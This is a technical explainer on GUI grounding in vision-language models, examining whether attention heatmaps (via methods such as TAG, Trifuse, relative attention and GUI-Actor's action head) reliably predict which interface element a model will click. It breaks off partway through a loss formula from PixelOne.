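# Do attention peaks in vision-language models show which interface element will be clicked?

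## Background: screenshots, patches, attention and clicks

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use such models to operate computers. A program takes a screenshot, passes it to the model with an instruction, carries out the click or keystroke the model returns, and takes the next screenshot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, from October 2025, describes a commercial system of this kind, in which the model takes text, screenshots and a history of recent actions as input and outputs a function call for the proposed next action.

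To click correctly, a model must find the place on a screenshot that a written instruction refers to, a task called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. The button, field or menu entry at that place is the target. Inside the model, a mechanism called attention gives each part of the screenshot a numerical weight, and anyone with access to the model's internals can display those weights over the image as a heatmap. The brightest area looks like a preview of the click. *V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a map as the model's "belief about the target interaction location". Whether that interpretation is right depends on how the model produces its clicks, and on whether the bright spot is meant to show the element the model will click or the one the user meant.

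### From screenshot to click

For example, a model might receive the instruction "close the first browser tab" with a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The target is a cross, perhaps 16 pixels wide, at the right end of the leftmost tab.

*GroundingPI* (2026) describes step by step how a model for pointing at things in images processes a screenshot. A vision encoder cuts the screenshot into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each. The model then joins every block of two by two neighbouring squares, and a small network called the projector converts the result into a visual token, which has the same format that the language model uses for words. In the rest of this report, a patch is the square of the image behind one visual token, which is 28 pixels wide in this model.

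The model accepts at most 1,024 visual tokens per image. The browser screenshot would need about 2,600, so it has to be shrunk, and each patch then covers roughly 45 by 45 pixels of the original screen. The little cross shares its patch with the end of the tab's title. On a professional display of 6,016 by 3,384 pixels, the same token limit makes each patch about 140 original pixels wide. Other set-ups use smaller patches. The evaluation in *Bel* (2026), for example, rounds each side of the image to a multiple of 28 pixels and shrinks only screenshots above about 12.8 million pixels, so patches are about 35 original pixels wide on the largest screens. Patch size limits what an attention map can show in any model. If one patch holds both the cross and part of the title, we can't tell from a bright patch there whether the click would close the tab or switch to it.

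*What Happens Before Decoding?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as a single row made up of the system prompt, the visual tokens and the instruction, in that order. The language model processes the whole row in one pass through its layers and then produces its answer token by token. The vocabulary of *GroundingPI* includes 1,000 tokens, numbered 0 to 999, that stand for positions along an axis. If the cross lies 230 pixels from the left edge and 18 from the top, the right answer is 120 across and 17 down. The surrounding program converts these numbers back to pixels and clicks there.

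### Attention as a share of a fixed total

Tokens exchange information inside the language model through attention. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. To work out how much one token takes from the others, the model multiplies its query with each of their keys (a dot product), scales the result, and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(\alpha_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha_j)}$$

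Here *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ the key of token *i*, *d* the number of entries in each vector, and *a*ᵢ the attention weight. The weights are all positive and add up to one.

Suppose the screenshot had only three patches and the vectors only four entries. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Patch A, the cross on the first tab, has the key (1, 1, 1, 1). Patch B, the cross on the second tab, has (1, 1, 0, 0), and patch C, an empty stretch of page, has (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.665 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.090 for C. The attention peak, the patch with the highest weight, is the correct cross.

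If the second tab changes colour and this raises the score of B from 1 to 2.5, the weights become 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. A loses almost half its weight even though nothing about it has changed, and the peak moves to the wrong tab. This kind of movement is called attention drift.

The existence of a peak is no evidence that the model has found anything, because softmax weights always add up to one, however poor the matches are. A screenshot with no browser in it still produces a peak somewhere. In an ordinary layer, text tokens also receive weight, and the image as a whole may get very little, but one patch still gets more than the others.

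In ordinary layers, every token also has a third vector, its value. The layer adds up the values in proportion to the weights and passes the mixture on. A weight therefore gives the share of a patch's value vector in the mixture, but not what that vector contained or what later layers did with it. The language model in *GroundingPI* has 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads that compute weights separately, so a single token has 1,152 attention maps. A published heatmap is a selection from these or an average over them.

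### Models that write coordinates and models that click where they attend

The model that answered "120, 17" is a coordinate-writing model, which generates its click position as ordinary text. A coordinate-free model instead takes its click directly from an attention map. This distinction is now standard enough that the results tables in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) group specialised models under these two headings. *GUI-Actor* (2025), an influential coordinate-free design, replaces the coordinates with a special token and applies the softmax formula above between that token and the patches.

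*GUI-Actor* argues for dropping coordinates partly because of problems they cause in training. Number tokens have no built-in connection to places on the screen. A button has many acceptable click points, and training on one of them penalises the rest. Coordinates are also much finer than the patches from which the model must infer them. Dropping coordinates also affects how heatmaps can be read, because the attention weights become the output, with no mixing step after them. In a plain coordinate-free model, the peak determines the click by construction, so the map can reasonably be called the model's "belief", though the peak may still be in the wrong place.

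*GUI-Actor* has an optional verifier, a second small model that checks up to 20 candidate patches, from highest weight to lowest, and accepts the first one it scores above a threshold. With the verifier on, the click can land on a lower-ranked candidate.

There is no such guarantee in a model that writes coordinates. The attention map is internal to the model, one of over a thousand in the example above, and the model writes the coordinates only after many further steps. Researchers have to measure whether the peak and the click tend to fall on the same element. Even if they do, the heatmap might only correlate with the click while some other part of the computation determines it.

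### Target, attended element, clicked element

This leaves three elements to distinguish: the target, which the user meant; the attended element, where attention peaks; and the clicked element. A figure in Chen and colleagues shows the first two for the instruction to close the Apple.com tab in Safari, with a green box around the correct element and a red box around the region with the highest attention. Those two boxes are enough for a coordinate-free model, but a figure for a coordinate-writing model would also need to mark the click.

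For "close the first browser tab", the possible combinations look like this to a person who sees only the heatmap:

| Peak | Click | Effect on the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| First tab | First tab | Justified confidence |
| Second tab | Second tab | Justified alarm, and a correct forecast of the click |
| First tab | Second tab | False reassurance |
| Second tab | First tab | False alarm |
| Second tab | Third tab | Justified alarm, but a wrong forecast |

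The third row is the most worrying case for a supervisor who wants to stop bad clicks before they happen. In that case, the heatmap highlights the right tab, the supervisor approves, and the agent closes the wrong tab. High average accuracy does little to rule this out, because the supervisor needs the map to be informative specifically when the model is about to make a mistake.

A developer who is debugging already knows the click was wrong and wants to know why. If attention peaked on the target but the click landed elsewhere, that suggests the error arose when the model wrote the coordinates, whereas a peak on the wrong tab suggests that the model chose the wrong element. Lin and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they track attention separately through right and wrong answers. They trace wrong clicks to a choice of region made largely before the first coordinate. The supervisor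 needs only reliable agreement between peak and click, but the developer needs the attended region to have influenced the click, since otherwise correcting the attention would not fix the error.

### Scoring the clicks

The usual metric is element accuracy, the share of test items on which the click falls inside the bounding box, a rectangle that annotators have drawn around the correct element. Because this metric measures only clicks, a model can score well even if its attention maps make no sense.

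The box only approximates what the user meant, because web pages often offer the same action in two places, such as a product's picture and its title. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, executed the clicks of three models on two working web applications and compared each result with that of clicking the target. Of the clicks that fell outside the box, about one in five on a code-hosting site and one in three in an online shop did exactly what the instruction asked. For still screenshots they relied on human judges, who accepted 6.4% of the clicks outside the box overall and 14.4% of those on web pages. Correcting for this changes a model's score by only 0.2 to 1.8 points on the benchmark ScreenSpot-v2. The same problem affects attention maps, because a peak on a duplicate link counts as a peak on the wrong element even though a click there would have worked.

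Three benchmarks recur in this literature. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). It is a corrected version of an earlier benchmark, and its images are fairly low-resolution. Yuan and colleagues report that the leading open models score 93 to 96% on it, so it no longer separates good models well.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel (*ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*). Many of the targets in its 1,581 tasks are tiny icons in crowded toolbars. In *ScreenSpot Pro Lite*, a selection of 500 of these tasks, no target covers more than about 2% of the screen. Icons are much harder for models to find than text. In tests by *GroundingPI*, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B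 found 75% of the text targets in programming tools but 30% of the icons.

OSWorld-G has 564 items that test text matching, element recognition, layout understanding and fine manipulation. Of these, 54 refer to something that is not on the screen, so the right response is to refuse. These 54 are awkward for attention maps because softmax always yields a peak.

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen quickly. The best model at the benchmark's launch scored 18.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports 92.7% for that model without tools, against 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundingPI* tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reports 93.17%. Among specialised systems, *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) leads the official ranking with 85.33%. Its method asks a model for a point on the full screen and again on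 an enlarged crop, and consults a second model if the two points are more than 1% of the screen's width or height apart. It uses only the returned points, not attention. *Seg2Click* (2026), which clicks from a predicted mask of pixels, is closer to the coordinate-free line of work.

| System | Source of the click | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI-Actor*, 7B (2025) | Attention over patches | – | 44.6% | – |
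| Chen and colleagues, 7B (2026) | Attention over patches | 92.4% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| *Seg2Click*, 9B (October 2026) | Predicted pixel mask | 94.10% | 55.22% | – |
| *GroundingPI* (September 2026) | Written coordinates | 96.15% | 65.78% | 74.82% |
| Phoulady and Phoulady (November 2026) | Agreement between several predicted points | – | 85.33% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, as tested by *GroundingPI* | Internals not public | 97.88% | 93.17% | 86.70% |

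Phoulady and Phoulady also report 88.43% on a refined version of OSWorld-G, but they exclude the 54 items without a target, so this figure is not comparable to the 86.70% in the last row.

Computing an attention map requires access to a model's activations, which commercial services do not normally give outsiders. The published studies of attention peaks and clicks therefore use open models, mostly with a few billion parameters. A score near 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro was strong for such a model when *GUI-Actor* appeared, but it is well behind the best systems of late 2026.

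## Extracting an attention map from a model that writes coordinates

A model that writes coordinates doesn't output a heatmap. If it produces 1,152 attention maps per token, as in *GroundingPI*, an instruction of eight tokens and an answer of two coordinates give 11,520 maps to choose from. Making a single heatmap requires choosing which text token to read the attention from, which layers and heads to keep, how to combine them, and how to turn the high-attention patches into a point. These choices can move the peak from one element to another.

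The choice of token matters because each token supplies its own query vector and, since these models process text from left to right, can draw only on the tokens before it. In "close the first browser tab", the word "close" comes before the words that identify the tab, so its attention may spread over every cross on the screen. Only the last word can draw on the whole instruction. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, therefore read attention from the last text token to locate objects in photographs. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, used the token that starts the answer. Liu et al. (2026), in *Zoom to Essence*, take the attention while the model is writing the coordinates, when the map can change from one output token to the next.

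### TAG: attention from the model's own description

*Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration on interfaces. Its method, TAG (tuning-free attention-driven grounding), needs no training and runs on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model with 8.5 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads.

Instructions often name the target only indirectly. For example, "take a photo as input" implies a camera button without mentioning one. TAG therefore prompts the model to describe the relevant element first, then reads attention from the tokens of that description.

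MiniCPM cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A compression step then turns thousands of these squares into a fixed number *Q* of visual tokens, each of which mixes information from many squares, so a high weight on a visual token doesn't identify a single place on the screen. But the compression step is itself a form of attention, and its weights show how much each square contributed to each visual token. For this model, "patch" means one of the original squares.

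For each text token *j*, TAG ranks the heads by how much attention they place on the image in total. If *A*ₖ,ⱼ,q is the weight from text token *j* to visual token *q* in head *k*, the score is

$$s_{k,j} = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} A_{k,j,q}$$

The method keeps the ten heads with the highest scores, and does so separately for each text token because the ranking differs between tokens. It then combines the kept heads, passes the result back to the patches by matrix multiplication, and averages over the *T* tokens of the description:

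$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_{k,j}\, A_{k,j}, \qquad R_j = \bar{A}_j\, C, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_j$$

Here *N* is the number of heads, α is 1 for a kept head and 0 for the others, and *C* is the table of compression weights, with one row per visual token and one column per patch. Finally, TAG discards patches below a threshold of 0.5, groups the rest into connected regions, and clicks the centre of the region with the highest average.

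Suppose a search bar covers four patches in a row: a magnifying-glass icon, two patches of placeholder text and an empty patch. The example has one text token, two visual tokens and four heads, and we keep two of the heads.

| Head | Weight on visual token 1 | Weight on visual token 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

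Heads 1 and 2 stay. Their weights add up to 0.10 and 0.80, and dividing by four gives 0.025 and 0.200. Suppose visual token 1 took most of its content from the icon and visual token 2 took most of its content from the text:

$$(0.025,\ 0.200)\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} = (0.0375,\ 0.0825,\ 0.0825,\ 0.0225)$$

If we rescale the values so that the highest is 1, we get 0.45, 1, 1 and 0.27. Only the two text patches pass the threshold, and the click lands between them. With all four heads, the combined weights would be 0.150 and 0.225, and the patches would receive 0.1275, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.0375, which would put the peak on the icon.

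Xu and colleagues ran into this error when they looked for the text "Search artists, albums and more" in an input field. The average over all heads pointed to the search icon instead. For every word of the text, some heads peaked outside the correct box, while the heads with the highest scores tended to peak inside it. Keeping ten heads worked best in their tests, and keeping only one or all 1,024 did worse.

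### What TAG's scores measure

On ScreenSpot, the predecessor of ScreenSpot-v2, TAG reached an element accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 36.0% when the same model wrote a bounding box as text. SeeClick, which was trained for this task, reached 53.4%. Later papers list 57.5% for TAG, apparently because they weight the six benchmark categories by size.

TAG found text targets far more often than icons, a difference the average does not show. On mobile screens it found 88.3% of the text targets but only 29.3% of the icons, and on desktop screens it found 82.5% and 28.6%. This fits how the method works, since a word in the description can match the same word on the screen, but an icon has no word to match.

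On mobile text, most of the gain came from using attention instead of the boxes the model wrote. Those boxes scored 40.3%, while attention without any selection scored 71.8%. Reading attention from the description alone raised the score to 86.4%, filtering the heads alone raised it to 80.9%, and doing both raised it to 88.3%.

A second test suggests why the model's own boxes were so poor. Xu and colleagues cropped the home pages of 104 websites to ten aspect ratios and asked the model to locate text on them. On 4:3 images, written boxes scored 80.2% and TAG scored 82.6%. On tall, narrow 9:21 images, written boxes fell to 13.6% while TAG stayed at 80.3%. The model could evidently still match the text to the right part of the image, but it couldn't express the position in numbers. The researchers suspect that its training data included few images of such shapes.

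These figures all compare the map with the target rather than with the click, but they imply that the map and the click often disagree. If the map is right on 54.8% of the items and the written box on 36.0%, then on at least 18.8% of them the map's point falls inside the target while the written box is wrong. The two outputs also come from different runs. TAG reads attention while the model is describing an element, whereas the written boxes come from prompting the model directly for a box, so the map does not trace the computation that produced the box.

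### Ranking heads by how compact their attention is

In *Trifuse*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the rules for both tokens and heads. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller and more recent open model. They compare each instruction token's vector with the vectors of all patches, add up the similarities above 0.5, and keep the token with the highest sum. They don't ask for a description.

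For the heads, *Trifuse* uses spatial entropy, a measure of how scattered a map is. The method groups a head's map into connected regions and computes the share *R*ⱼ of the attention mass that falls in each:

$$H = -\sum_{j} R_j \log R_j$$

A head with all its attention in one region has an entropy of 0. With 90% in one region and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33, and with four equal regions it is 1.39. *Trifuse* keeps the six heads with the lowest entropies and weights them by a softmax over their negative entropies, so more compact heads get more weight. If only two heads were left, with entropies of 0 and 1.39, their weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

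Tests of the attention map on its own, without the other parts of *Trifuse*, show how much these choices matter:

| Tokens and heads | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, all heads | 10.2% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| Top token, heads in layers 16 to 32 | 14.9% | 13.8% | 6.2% | 14.9% |
| All tokens, top six heads | 42.5% | 40.9% | 5.8% | 18.6% |
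| Last token, top six heads | 53.7% | 52.1% | 7.3% | 23.7% |
| Top token, top six heads | 58.5% | 54.7% | 8.0% | 28.0% |

The model and the screenshots are the same in every row. The obvious method, averaging over all heads, locates about one target in ten on ScreenSpot, while a careful selection of heads locates more than half. A heatmap that misses the target may therefore reflect a bad selection of heads rather than the model's choice of element.

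It is less clear why the selection works. Ma and colleagues attribute the top token's success to its meaning. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) use a similar ranking of tokens in *GUI-AIMA* to weight the heads of a model they train, but they found that the top-ranked token is often not the most meaningful word.

A more serious weakness of low entropy is that a head can concentrate on the wrong place. Kang and colleagues tested several selection rules on photographs with the model LLaVA-1.5-13B, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. When they picked three heads separately for each photograph, 29.8% of boxes were correct using entropy alone, 23.7% using total attention on the image alone, and 67.4% using both. The best result, 87.2%, came from using the same three heads for all photographs. To find these heads, which they call localization heads,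 they ran the model on 1,000 examples, dropped the heads with little attention on the image, and picked the ones that were most often among the ten with the lowest entropy.

TAG ranks heads by total attention and *Trifuse* ranks them by entropy, and both repeat the ranking for every token. Similar rules did worst on photographs. Those results may not carry over directly, since the models and images differ and *Trifuse* clearly gets useful maps from its rule. Still, fixed heads have an advantage for monitoring a model, because maps from different screenshots come from the same part of the network and are easier to compare.

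### From patches to a point

TAG clicks the centre of a region, which can go wrong when the region covers two elements. Kang and colleagues show a failure in which the request was for the third banana from the right and a localization head highlighted both the third and the fourth. If two neighbouring tabs are highlighted this way, the centre of the merged region may fall on the border between them. *Trifuse* instead takes the patch with the highest value, crops a window around it with half the width and height of the screenshot, enlarges the window, and runs the whole procedure again. The second pass raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.1% on ScreenSpot and from 9.2% to 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where many targets are smaller than a patch.

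*Trifuse* gets those scores by combining attention with two other heatmaps, one from a program that reads the text on the screen and one from a program that detects and captions icons. It multiplies the three maps, which favors patches that all three support, and averages the product with a second map made of strong individual peaks. A peak with no support from the other two maps keeps about 62% of its height, while a well-supported one can grow by up to half. On ScreenSpot, attention alone scored 58.5%, screen text alone 22.1% and icon captions alone 26.7%. A plain average of the three maps scored 63.3%, and the full combination scored 81.1%.

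The combined map locates the target more accurately, but it no longer shows the model's attention alone. In one published example, an icon can be located from the captions but not from attention or screen text, and the combined map peaks in the right place. That map would mislead anyone using it to predict what the model will click, because the correct peak came from a different program.

Like TAG, *Trifuse* needs no training, but it is more accurate. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, TAG scores 51.2% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 3.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 82.6% and 18.9% for *Trifuse* with the 3B model and 86.9% and 29.7% with a 7B model. Attention was originally used because the model's written coordinates were worse, but that is mostly no longer true. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 16.1% with written coordinates, twice the 8.0% of its attention map alone. On ScreenSpot-v2,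 Ma and colleagues report 55.0% for the model's written coordinates, about the same as its attention map, while Zhou and colleagues report 80.9%, which is close to the full *Trifuse* system. Different prompts could explain this gap. Compared with the higher figure, the extra programs and the second look in *Trifuse* add less than two points over asking the model for coordinates.

Newer training-free methods mostly use attention as an aid or not at all. Liu et al. have the model describe what the target looks like and use its attention to zoom in step by step. *MHVF* (2026) searches over several candidate answers, guided by a verification step. All the training-free attention scores above are far below those of the best systems of late 2026, so the remaining use of these maps is to examine a model. For that purpose, errors in the map matter more than the score.

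### Visual attention sinks

Some bright patches have nothing to do with the instruction. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), the group that also found the localization heads, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps for different words. In a given image, the same patches received high weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup", although neither object was there.

Language models do the same with text, placing large weights on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops or the start-of-input marker. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant.

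Kang and colleagues found a way to recognise visual sinks without looking at the attention weights. Inside the model, each token is a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In sink tokens, a few of these numbers are enormous, and they sit at the same places in the list for every image: entries 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and entries 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The marker at the beginning of the input has its extreme values in the same entries. The test compares the largest of these entries with the typical size of all *D* entries:

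$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \left| \frac{x[d]}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x[i]^2}} \right|$$

A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. If the typical size is 2 and entry 1415 has the value 60, φ is 30, so the token is a sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values appear in the second layer and persist through the last layer.

To test whether sinks matter, the researchers blocked text tokens from attending to them, and the model's performance barely changed. Performance dropped considerably when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens instead. Sinks matter little because their value vectors are so short that even a large attention weight adds little. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds 0.03, while an ordinary patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 adds 0.10. A heatmap shows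 only the weights, so the sink looks six times as important as the patch even though it contributes less than a third as much.

The weight on a sink may still serve a purpose. Kang and colleagues also tried moving 60% of the attention on sinks to other visual tokens. Doing this only in heads that focus on the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the question-answering benchmark GQA from 62.0% to 63.5%, but doing it in all heads left the model unable to answer anything. So the content of a sink is dispensable, but many heads seem to need a token that absorbs unused weight.

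Sinks are easy to mistake for attention to an element because their position doesn't distinguish them. In one set of photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in background regions, but so were 82.9% of all visual tokens, and almost one sink in ten was on an object. On a screenshot, a sink on a toolbar button would look just like attention to that button. The selection rules above can still favor a head that puts most of its weight on one sink, because such a head has a high total on the image, which TAG favors, and low entropy, which *Trifuse* favors. A simple check is to change the instruction. If "close the first browser tab" and "open the settings" both produce a peak on the same patch, the peak is little evidence of which element either instruction refers to.

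Kang and colleagues ran no tests on interfaces, and later work shows that their findings depend on the kind of sink and on the model. The vision encoder has its own sinks. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), these are different tokens from the language model's sinks, and the language model places little attention on them. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that they still significantly affect the output. Deleting every token that looks like a sink is therefore riskier than the blocking experiment suggests.

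The most recent study, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), covers ten newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. It counts a visual token as a sink if it lies outside the target's box and receives more than 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread equally over all tokens. The key vectors of these sinks point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so a query that matches the text sink also matches them, whatever they depict. Some of the ten models have no visual sinks, so a heatmap tool that removes sinks has to be adjusted to each model.

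### Relative attention

Zhang and colleagues deal with irrelevant peaks without identifying sinks first. They run the model twice on the same image, once with the actual question *q* and once with a neutral prompt *q*′, "Write a general description of the image." Both times they read the attention from the token that starts the answer and average it over the heads of each layer. Then they divide one map by the other, patch by patch:

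$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

After the division, a sink that receives 0.20 under both prompts has a value of 1. A button that receives 0.06 under the actual instruction and 0.01 under the neutral prompt has a value of 6, so the peak moves from the sink to the button. The division also lowers the value of anything that draws attention under any prompt, such as a large colourful banner.

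The relative map requires a second run, and its ratios don't show how much attention each region received. An empty corner of the screen that goes from 0.00005 to 0.0004 gets a value of 8 and scores higher than the button, although both weights are negligible. It makes sense to compare the relative map with the original and to distrust peaks that appear only in the relative one.

The same researchers tried a variant that needs no neutral prompt. They set negative gradients to zero and multiply each attention weight by its gradient. The gradient measures how much a small increase in the weight would raise the probability of the model's most likely first answer token. This ties the map more closely to the answer the model is about to give, whereas relative attention only shows how the question changed the model's attention.

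To test relative attention, Zhang and colleagues used 4,370 questions about text in photographs, each with a box around the answer in the image. They divided the relative attention inside the box by the average over all boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. In four models, this ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers. It was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

They trace many of the wrong answers to poor perception of detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 39.4% of the questions about very small text correctly, and 70.0% when it also received an enlarged crop of the relevant area. Choosing the crop by relative attention raised accuracy across all text sizes from 47.8% to 55.2%. The tests used questions rather than clicks, but if the same holds for interfaces, attention is as likely to peak in the right place before a mistake as before a correct action, so a supervisor could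 not use the map to tell which will follow.

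## Training the attention map to choose the click

Methods that need no training have to pick a useful attention map out of a thousand or more, in a model that wasn't trained to point with its attention. A developer can instead choose one map in advance, train it to concentrate attention on the correct element, and click where attention is highest. *GUI-Actor* did this in 2025 with an extra attention layer on top of an existing model. *GUI-AIMA*, by Zhou and colleagues, does it with the attention heads the model already has. In both cases, a program computes the click directly from the trained map, but the rule that reduces the map's hundreds or thousands of weights to a single point sometimes picks an element that holds less attention than another.

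### How GUI-Actor computes its map

GUI-Actor starts from an open vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL. When the user asks it to close the first browser tab, for example, it writes a click command with a special token, ACTOR, in place of the coordinates. This token comes after the screenshot and the instruction, so its vector in the last layer of the language model can hold information from both.

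The extra component, called the action head, compares that vector with every patch. It takes the patch vectors as they enter the language model and passes them through a self-attention layer, in which the patches exchange information. A patch with the left half of a button can then take account of the patch with the right half. The ACTOR vector *h* and the resulting patch vectors ṽᵢ come from opposite ends of the language model, so their entries don't correspond to each other. Two small networks, one for each kind of vector, project them into a shared space with *d* dimensions. There the head computes dot products and applies the softmax:

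$$z = \mathrm{MLP}_1(h), \qquad z_i = \mathrm{MLP}_2(\tilde v_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(z^\top z_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

These weights are divided among the patches alone, not the text tokens. The patch vectors are the same for every instruction about a given screenshot, so the instruction can change the map only through the ACTOR vector.

Training requires a correct map for comparison. GUI-Actor labels every patch that the target's bounding box covers, wholly or in part, with *y*ᵢ = 1 and every other patch with 0. Dividing by the number of positive patches gives a distribution *p*, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and the map:

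$$p_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}, \qquad L = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

The loss is zero only if the target's patches share all the attention equally. A second, standard next-token loss trains the model to write the click command and the ACTOR token.

Under these labels, every part of a button is a correct place to click, but the labels are imprecise at the edges. If a 16-pixel cross lies inside a 45-pixel patch, the whole patch counts as correct, although the cross fills only about an eighth of its area.

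### From map to click

A copy of the program that runs the model, *GUI-Actor / gui_actor /inference.py*, contains the rule for choosing the click. The program first discards every patch whose weight is no more than 30% of the highest weight on the map. It then groups the remaining patches into regions, connecting those that share an edge, and computes the average weight of each region. It places the click at the centre of the region with the highest average, weighting each patch's position by the patch's weight.

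Because the rule uses the average, the winning region doesn't always contain the brightest patch. Suppose one region contains the brightest patch, with a weight of 0.22, and three patches with weights of 0.07, while another contains four patches with weights of 0.12. The first region averages 0.1075 and the second 0.12, so the model clicks the second. Someone who looks only for the brightest patch can therefore predict the wrong click, even in a model that clicks where it attends.

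### When the target has most of the attention and loses

The opposite problem is that the target can hold most of the attention without having the highest peak. Suppose the instruction is "open the settings" and the settings button covers four patches, each with a weight of 0.15. A bell icon covers one patch with a weight of 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is spread over 150 patches at 0.001 each. The button holds 60% of the attention, but the patch with the highest weight is on the bell.

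The threshold here is 30% of 0.25, or 0.075, so only the button and the bell remain as regions. Which one receives the click depends on the rule:

| Rule | Settings button | Bell icon | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single patch | 0.15 | 0.25 | Bell |
| Highest average in a region (GUI-Actor's code) | 0.15 | 0.25 | Bell |
| Highest total in a region | 0.60 | 0.25 | Settings |
| Largest region | 4 patches | 1 patch | Settings |

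GUI-Actor groups patches into regions, but the grouping doesn't help in this case because averaging removes the larger element's advantage. *Seg2Click* uses a pixel mask instead of an attention map and clicks the centre of the mask's largest connected region.

Choosing by total attention or by size would cause the reverse error. If the target is a small icon with a single patch at 0.25 and the distractor is a panel with six patches at 0.08 each, the panel wins under both rules, with a total of 0.48. The average correctly favours the icon. Professional software has many small icons, so replacing the average with a sum could easily cause more wrong clicks than it prevents.

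The loss can't distinguish the failed map from a successful one. For the map with the bell, each of the four target patches has a label of 0.25 and a weight of 0.15, so

$$L = 4 \times 0.25 \times \ln\frac{0.25}{0.15} \approx 0.51$$

The bell doesn't appear in this sum because its label is zero. Compare two other maps for the same screenshot:

| Weights on the target's patches | Highest weight elsewhere | Loss | Click |
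|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 | Wrong |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.51 | Right |
| 0.50, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.004 | 1.42 | Right |

The second map has the same loss as the first and produces a correct click. The third also produces a correct click, with a clear peak inside the button, but its loss is almost three times as high because its attention is uneven across the four patches.

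Training still pushes attention away from distractors. The gradient of the loss with respect to a patch's score is *a*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, which is 0.25 for the bell, −0.10 for each patch of the button and 0.001 for each of the faint patches. The next training step therefore lowers the bell's score more than any other. The problem would disappear if training brought the loss to zero on every screenshot, but in practice it stops well short of that, and on a new screenshot the amount of attention on the target doesn't determine which element gets the click. One response is the extra penalty on background attention that Chen and colleagues add to GUI-Actor's loss.

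*PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that something similar happens in trained models at the scale of single pixels. Its model selects the patch with the highest score, then the pixel with the highest score inside that patch. In the paper's example, ten target pixels have a probability of 0.09 each and one pixel outside the target has 0.10. The click misses, even though the target has 90% of the probability. A loss based only on the target's total probability would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, which is close to the minimum of zero.

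Their alternative compares a target pixel *k* with all the pixels *v* in the same patch that lie outside the target, using the scores *z* before the softmax:

$$\ell_k = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{v} e^{z_v - z_k}\Big)$$

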